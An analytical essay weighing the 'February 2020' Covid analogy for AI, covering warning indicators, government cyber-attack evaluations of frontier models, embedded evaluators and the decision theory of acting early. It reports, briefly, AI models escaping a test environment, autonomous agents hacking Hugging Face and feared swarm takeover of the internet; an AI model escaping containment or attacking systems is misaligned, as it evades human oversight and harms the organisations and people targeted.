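Many readers thought Shumer was predicting more immediate effects. Weeks summarised his comparison as "sudden, total disruption" and objected that companies need years to change. On that reading, the essay was wrong by spring, because nothing like the office closures of March 2020 had happened. Shumer did write that the effects would take time to ripple through the economy. But he opened by describing how the pandemic changed the world in about three weeks, so he is partly responsible for readers expecting AI to do the same.

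## Whether the effects will be visible in time to respond

If AI takes years to change daily life, people should be able to see the change and respond before it is complete. In February 2020, people could not watch the virus spread. Few countries could test widely, so most infections went unrecorded. People passed the virus on before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill, and so had no reason to see a doctor. Deaths were much harder to miss, but they came about three weeks after infection.

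Testing is easier for AI in one respect, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas health officials had to look for the virus among millions of people. Every copy of a model is the same, so testing one reveals what the others can do. The analogy holds better for silent infection, because a company can use a powerful model internally before outsiders know it exists. Job losses are the closest equivalent to deaths, since many people fear them and they are slow to show up in the statistics.

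### What there is to watch

In his exchange with Krakovna, Matthew Barnett expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars. Anyone can now follow several kinds of evidence, which measure different things and arrive at different times:

| Indicator | What it measures | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | What a model can do under test conditions | From before release to a few months after |
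| Usage | How many people use AI, and for what | Weeks for companies' own logs, six months or more for some surveys |
| Revenue | What customers will pay | Weeks to months |
| Incidents | Harm, or a near miss, that somebody detected and disclosed | Days to months |
| Jobs | Employment in occupations exposed to AI | About two months for payroll records, years to separate AI from other causes |

The usage figures need the most care. Anthropic (2026) samples conversations with its Claude models and can track use by the hour, but it sees only its own customers and publishes monthly totals. Surveys cover the wider population but are slower and hard to compare. A review by Brookings, a US think tank, cites one survey in which 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, and another in which 56% of adults used AI tools in 2025. These two figures can't be used to measure growth,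 because the surveys covered different age groups and asked about different things.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the quantity grows. Covid infections that doubled every three days grew 128-fold in the three weeks before the resulting deaths appeared. In two months, METR's time horizon grows by 22% if it doubles every seven months, or by 41% if it doubles every four. AI figures would have to be between 28 and 49 months old to be as out of date as Covid deaths were. Evaluations and revenue figures are much more recent than that. Job figures might be that out of date, if we include the time firms need to adopt a model and economists need to establish that AI caused the change.

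### A warning from computer security

Computer security is the best test so far of whether people get a useful warning, because separate figures exist for what AI can do, how defenders respond and what attackers do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

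AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median cost for the newer model was $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

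The test was easier than a real attack. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. There were also no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models might do for an attacker who had removed the safeguards and was targeting a company with no active defenders.

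A pass-or-fail test like this also gives little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every attempt, and its successor succeeded in every run it finished. Tests with several levels of difficulty are more informative because they show both how much models have improved and how much room remains. The security firm Irregular compared the same two models on real software and hardware and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category.

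AISI was also measuring the trend, and saw the danger growing but underestimated the speed. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, and the two models that finished the small network then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Many forecasters also underestimated the speed of progress on other tests.

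### From software flaws to attacks

In 2026, researchers were using AI to find flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

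If the exploited share stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would still double with the total, from about 670 of the 2025 flaws to about 1,400 of the 2026 ones. Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose less, by 37% over a year in which published flaws grew by 105%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Talos, the Cisco research group that made the comparison, expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

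Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Published flaws rose partly because more organisations are now allowed to register them, and the lists of exploited flaws record when a flaw was added, not when attackers first used it. This delay also makes the exploited share look too low while the total is growing, just as dividing deaths by cases made Covid look milder early on. If published flaws double in a year and confirmation takes three months, the share is about 16% too low, a much smaller error than the three-week lag caused for Covid.

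AI-assisted attacks rose several months after the warnings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 22 September, Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The rise may therefore have begun at about the time of his September article.

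On the whole, this warning sign worked as it should. Defenders had about five months between the first successful test and the rise in attacks, and at least the software makers used that time. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with noisy, easily detected tools, and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Good information did not much help the organisations that suffered, which had usually failed to take precautions they already knew about, like the countries that did not stock up on protective equipment in February 2020.

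Defenders may also have less warning next time. Companies can put safeguards on the models they run, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models in AISI's internal security tests, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. At the 2025 gap, an open-weight model would match April's result between October 2026 and February 2027. It would match GPT-6.2 Astra's between May and September 2027, or sooner if the gap keeps shrinking. AISI cautions that it cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, but these estimates give defenders a rough deadline, which nobody had for the virus.

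### What the companies keep inside

Seeing the effects in time depends on somebody testing a model and publishing the results. AISI, a government agency, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, and published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The agency therefore knew about the model before the public did, and OpenAI knew before either.

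Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. In early December Anthropic disclosed an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for the best public model, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a note on LessWrong. That gap is about the same as the one between two recent Claude releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It is modest, but outsiders know its size only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The gap would matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research sharply, because the company could then make several generations of progress before releasing anything.

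Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even good access would be enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he reviewed Anthropic's tests of whether its newest model could help someone create biological weapons. Expert graders estimated that work done with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but they also found persistent failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher risk threshold, but he objected to the method because the scores rise a little each time, nobody has specified which score would cross the threshold, and at some point a model will overcome the remaining weaknesses. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

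Mowshowitz was harsher about AI that automates AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic go almost twice as fast, but Anthropic still decided that its threshold for that risk had not been reached. He thought this was plainly wrong. The disagreement shows a weakness that better tests would not remove, because the company being tested decides which results count as a warning.

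Two companies have tried to give outsiders more access. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

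Embedded evaluators can notice a powerful internal model or a sudden change in the pace of research months before customers would. Comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority, because they are there by invitation and don't have the legal powers that bank examiners have. Redaction can also remove the most useful part of their findings, as it did in METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic. The public then learns that trustworthy people are worried, but not exactly why.

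### Whether anything can serve as a fire alarm

People may also fail to react to a danger they can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two accomplices of the experimenters sat in the room and ignored it. The students saw that the others looked calm and concluded that nothing was wrong.

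Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door. It is useful mainly because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that there would be no such signal for general AI. Experts would not provide one, because people often badly misjudge how close a breakthrough is, even their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait to worry until it is socially acceptable will wait too long.

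This describes early 2020 quite well. For several weeks, fear of ridicule kept Scott Aaronson from acting on what he already believed. School closures and lockdown orders then served as an alarm, letting people act without that fear.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms, so alarms cannot be as decisive as he suggested. Groups can also overcome their embarrassment in other ways. When evidence accumulates, respected people speak up, or someone raises the subject, it becomes a little easier for the next person to take the danger seriously. People worried about AI have had years for this to happen, while the students in the smoky room had a few minutes.

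The events of September 2026 support Grace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that by the end of the week Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed with him.

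Several events had made this respectable. Hundreds of autonomous AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei and Coxon both cited the attack. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. Voters had also turned against data centres that spring, which Lichtenberg thinks made the public more receptive. He adds that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. Coxon's 100 million views measure attention, so they aren't evidence that he is right.

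Yudkowsky can still argue that this was not a fire alarm. People leave a building when the alarm rings, but governments took little binding action after Coxon's post. Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta also continued to reject the warning, so there was no common understanding that there was a fire. Contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction, public alarm about AI is now socially acceptable, but that has been less useful than he and Grace might have hoped.

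### What the public expects

Shumer's complaint that nobody is paying attention was already doubtful when he made it. Nearly 52,000 Americans answered the first Anthropic Public Record survey in November and December 2025, two months before his essay. Of these, 64% feared AI would cause job losses, and this was the most common fear in every state (Anthropic, 2026).

In a later survey, in August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed widely about its future. For example, 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

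This pattern partly supports the February 2020 analogy. Americans in March 2020 had also seen the case counts but remembered the growth as close to linear. Suppose a quantity rose from 50 to 100 in the past year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 50 a year predicts 300 in four years, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 1,600. If that is why the public and Anthropic's staff disagree, publishing more evaluations will not resolve the disagreement, because both groups already accept the current results.

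But the survey cannot show that this is the reason. Anthropic's staff may know about unreleased models, and people who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to go and work there. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff also said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. The two groups may be extrapolating in the same way from different experiences of AI.

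The public isn't dismissing AI the way people dismissed the virus. Sacher and colleagues put each person's survey answers into an economic model. The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, more than double the usual rate, and the median for Anthropic's staff was 17.1%.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the groups' jobs. More than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so of their own jobs. Both could be right, because many people at Anthropic write software and most Americans do not. But the question about a Nobel-level discovery was the same for everyone, and events since August, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months after the survey, support the staff's view.

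## Whether it is better to act before the evidence is clear

People can agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about whether to wait for more evidence before acting. Shumer said that even a 20% chance of his being right was enough reason to warn people. Whether it is also enough reason for them to act depends on the action they are considering.

A simple rule from decision theory shows why. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the extra loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of acting now. Acting now is better when

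p × L > C

C is the cost of taking precautions now. L is the total loss from delay if the threat proves real, including whatever people would have to spend later on the same precautions. It is better to act now if the probability that the threat is real is above the break-even point, C/L.

### A hospital's decision

Suppose a hospital could spend $1 million preparing to work on paper for a fortnight, in case hackers using AI disable its computers. Its managers see a 10% chance of such an attack in the next year, and an attack would cost the hospital $20 million more if it had not prepared. (All these numbers are invented.) Waiting has an expected loss of $2 million, so the hospital should spend the $1 million. Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

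| Situation | Chance of attack | Extra loss from waiting | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | $20m | $2m | $1m | Act |
| Attack less likely | 3% | $20m | $0.6m | $1m | Wait |
| Hospital can prepare quickly later | 10% | $4m | $0.4m | $1m | Wait |
| Attack less likely, but hospital can resell equipment for $0.7m | 3% | $20m | $0.6m | $0.32m | Act |
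| Hospital is stuck with slow software that costs $3m more | 10% | $20m | $2m | $3.7m | Wait |

In the last two rows, the resale value and the additional $3 million matter only if no attack comes. An action the hospital can mostly undo is worth taking at a 3% chance of attack, while one it cannot undo is a mistake even at 10%.

Exponential growth makes waiting more expensive. Suppose a threat has already done $1 million of damage, the damage is doubling steadily, and a $1 million measure would stop it. The break-even probability, above which acting now has a lower expected cost than waiting, is then 1/2^(w/T), where w is the length of the wait and T is the doubling time. It halves with each doubling time spent waiting.

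| Doubling time | Length of wait | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as for Covid | 1 week | 20% |
| 3 days, as for Covid | 3 weeks | 0.8% |
| 7 months, as for METR's time horizon | 3 weeks | 93% |
| 7 months | 1 year | 30% |
| 4 months, METR's more recent trend | 1 year | 12.5% |

Someone facing a Covid-like threat should wait three weeks only if they are more than 99% sure it is a false alarm. At AI's pace, a three-week wait does very little harm, so it makes sense to wait for a good study due next month. Waiting a year is much harder to justify. All of this assumes that the damage from AI grows as fast as the time horizon, which nobody has shown.

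### Four things people mean by acting

The rule gives no answer until someone names the action, because C and L both depend on it.

Learning to use AI takes little money but a fair amount of time. Shumer's six-month programme takes about 180 hours, which are worth $5,400 to someone who values an hour at $30. If he is wrong, the learner loses most of that unless the tools are useful anyway. Shumer expects today's models to be obsolete in a year and people to have to rebuild the routines they develop now, which is a reason to wait, but he argues that the habit of learning new tools will last. His advice to save money is less risky, because a saver who turns out to be wrong still has the savings. A teenager who gives up on a profession because of his essay would find it harder to recover from a mistake.

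Stockpiling is cheaper still. Jurkovic's family can eat their two weeks of food if nothing happens, and it would also be useful in a power cut. He sees a 5–20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has taken over or badly disrupted everyday life. Faisal notes that Jurkovic has acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers. The food would help in a disruption but not in a takeover, so only part of that 5–20% is relevant to the decision. But the stockpile costs so little that a much smaller probability would justify it.

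Governments can also build the capacity to test AI and respond to accidents. This costs money every year, but it can help even if they prepare for the wrong threat. The Bush administration planned mainly for a bird flu pandemic that never came. In 2009 the Obama administration used the same plan against swine flu, including its stockpile of 50 million courses of antiviral drugs and its method for speeding up vaccine production. The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2010) credits the plan with helping to keep that outbreak under control.

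Some of this preparation takes little effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because a rule required it to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Governments can create exceptions to such rules years before they need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people cannot leave every problem to future AI systems, because institutions take time to improve and agreements to share power are feasible only before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

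Of the four, slowing AI development would do the most harm if the alarm is false. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

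He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to make later models safe, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, acting early can be nearly useless when nobody knows how to use the extra time. However, his position is convenient for Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 and would have more to gain now from an orderly race.

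Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On METR's trend, six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double.

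Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to think the delay would cost the company much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The other three actions do not have this difficulty. A family that stores food is safer whatever its neighbours do, but a company that slows down alone may just let a less careful one overtake it.

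The rule is also least reliable when L is human extinction, because almost any probability then seems to justify almost any sacrifice. The same reasoning would support both slowing AI down and racing to build it first, if each side believes that its policy reduces the chance of extinction, and the size of the loss cannot settle which side is right.

### The vaccine for a pandemic that never came

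The best-known example of acting too early on a disease is the US swine flu programme of 1976. That February, doctors at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, found recruits with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed it had spread from person to person among more than 200 of them. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population.

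*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not resume production for several months. The March memo to the health secretary used much the same reasoning as the decision rule, arguing that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

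Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a rate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which implies about 450 cases. If these patients fared as people with the syndrome generally do, between 14 and 45 of them died and about 90 could not walk six months later.

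The budget was $137 million, but the damage to trust may have been worse. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) described a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review commissioned by the next health secretary. A false alarm therefore makes the next true one less effective, and the simple rule leaves that out unless C includes it.

Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer directed the CDC at the time and lost his job over the programme, so he had an interest in defending it. The principle also doesn't specify how much overreaction is too much.

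One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it, which would have separated the decision to produce it from the riskier decision to inject it. The case for production was strong, because the roosters made it urgent and a mistake would have wasted only money. Injections could cause irreversible harm, and a search of the communities around Fort Dix had found no more swine flu. Officials reasonably feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. At the pace they eventually achieved, vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken almost a year. Even so, the case for injecting people grew weaker with every month in which no new cases appeared.

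### Other alarms that failed

James Lewis makes a more general case against alarm in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He lists earlier predictions of catastrophe, such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine and fears that the earth could not support four billion people. People have also predicted since the early nineteenth century that machines would cause mass unemployment. Lewis thinks exaggerated fear leads to rules that stifle economies, which hurts poor people more than elites.

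A list of failed predictions is a good reason to start with a low p, but it provides no information about L, and Lewis chose only alarms he considers false. One of his examples is also weak. He mocks a pundit who predicted in 2019 that a new pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, objecting that Covid killed seven million people in three years. Seven million is roughly the number of deaths countries officially reported. The WHO estimated that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was not far off. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe, so even he does not think every alarm of this kind is false.

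Some critics of alarm about AI also want governments to act. In RealClearWorld, the retired US Army colonel Joe Buccino complained that Shumer compared AI to Covid without explaining how it would do harm, apart from taking jobs. He thinks apocalyptic warnings make citizens feel helpless and help companies argue that only AI developers understand AI well enough to regulate it. Yet he wants the government to test high-risk systems before buying them, and to let agencies such as the Department of Transportation oversee AI in their own fields. He supports building this capacity without believing that a catastrophe is approaching.

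### Readers who think lockdown was the mistake

The analogy assumes that people regret acting too late in 2020, but many Americans regret the lockdowns instead, and to them "this is February 2020" sounds like the start of another panic. A reply to Shumer on The Cannon Online called his essay an almost exact replay of the messages of 2020. It quoted advisers to the British government who had wanted to increase the "perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people. It likened Shumer's instruction to practise with AI every day to the instructions to wear masks and keep apart, and asserted that the restrictions did nearly nothing to stop the disease.

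Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, offer much better evidence in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They show that experts who planned for pandemics before 2020 thought the evidence for many of these measures was weak and warned about the harm they could do. They also find that Democratic states in the US generally kept restrictions for longer than Republican ones, yet the two groups had similar Covid death rates until vaccines became available. Macedo and Lee criticise officials and scientists for neglecting the harm done by restrictions and treating reasonable dissent as illegitimate.

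The comparison of states is suggestive but has two problems. First, the virus hit some Democratic states, including New York, early and hard, which raised their death rates and gave them a reason to be strict. Second, nearly all states closed down within a few weeks of each other, so comparing them is more useful for judging how long restrictions should last than whether to start them a week sooner. The estimates of lives that an earlier start would have saved concern the latter question.

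One can consistently believe that governments acted too late in March 2020 and that they kept their measures in place for too long. Hallett's suggestion that earlier, milder measures might have made lockdown shorter or unnecessary fits both beliefs. For AI, Macedo and Lee's argument supports giving an emergency measure an end date and publishing its expected downsides, whether or not the measure is a good idea.

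### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. According to the 2025 edition, if they act on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Sencer and Millar, for example, concluded that President Ford's public backing had made the swine flu programme harder to change or stop.

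People are not neutral between the two mistakes, because the cost of acting is immediate and the benefit comes later, if at all. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model this for people who might join forces to restrict AI that replaces workers. Each of them pays a cost c to join. If the movement wins, each receives a benefit b in every later period, which they discount at a rate r. Joining is worthwhile if

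(q₁ − q₀) × b/(eʳ − 1) > c

where q₁ is the chance of winning if everyone unites and q₀ is the chance if they do not. This is the decision rule again, with the increase in the chance of winning in place of p. Suppose that c is 2, b is 1 per year, and unity raises the chance of winning from 30% to 50%. A patient person with r = 0.05 values the expected gain at 3.9 and joins. An impatient one with r = 0.5 values it at only 0.3 and stays out.

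Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists. In 2022 some of them wanted to fight AI image generators immediately, while others looked at the flawed pictures these produced and decided to wait. Within a year the pictures had improved so much that many artists lost income. By then they also needed help from people in other professions, who were still waiting to act.

The model explains why people might wait too long, but it cannot show that they are doing so now. It assumes that the threat is serious and that restricting AI would benefit the people who join. The artists are also an example chosen with hindsight. Anyone who made the same argument about a technology that then stopped improving would have incurred c without any benefit.

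### Promises that depend on a warning sign

One way to reduce the dilemma is to agree now on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. People who think the sign is unlikely have little reason to object, because they don't expect to have to keep the promise. In 1976, for example, the US government could have made the swine flu vaccine and promised to begin injections as soon as doctors found a second outbreak.

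A warning sign has to come early enough for the response to work. If a response takes a year to organise and the measured quantity doubles every four months, people have to start by the time it reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, they can wait until it reaches 30% of that level. For a virus whose cases double every three days, even a three-week response has to start at 1/128 of the dangerous level, when the threat looks negligible. AI's slower doubling is an advantage, provided somebody knows what the dangerous level is.

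Several AI companies have made promises of this kind in their safety policies. According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in early November that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic later decided that it had not met the definition, and the promise is weaker because Anthropic made that decision itself.

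The waiting period that Amodei wants written into law would be somewhat harder to evade because it would begin when a company finishes training a model, which is easier for an outsider to check than the speed of research. Regulators would still have to define which models advance the frontier.

### Why acting early worked against Covid

Early action was valuable against Covid because of several features of the disease and of the measures against it. AI is known to share only some of them:

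| Feature | Covid in early 2020 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay quickly becomes expensive | Infections doubled about every three days | The time horizon doubles every four to seven months; no doubling time is known for harm |
| People can estimate the harm from what they measure | A roughly known share of infections ended in death | Nobody can convert test results into lost jobs or a chance of losing control |
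| A measure is known to work | Less contact meant fewer infections | Known for much of computer security, disputed for jobs and loss of control |
| The time gained has a use | Hospitals prepared and scientists developed vaccines | Researchers can study safety, but nobody knows how much time they need |
| Acting sooner makes the measure shorter | One model put full lockdown at 35 days instead of 69 | Unknown |
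| Acting alone helps | Yes, for households and countries | Yes for saving, learning and computer security, doubtful for slowing down |

Computer security has the most in common with Covid. Basic precautions would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw in the autumn of 2026, and an organisation that takes them benefits even if its competitors take none. They also protect against ordinary hackers, so they would be worth taking even if the warnings about AI turned out to be wrong.
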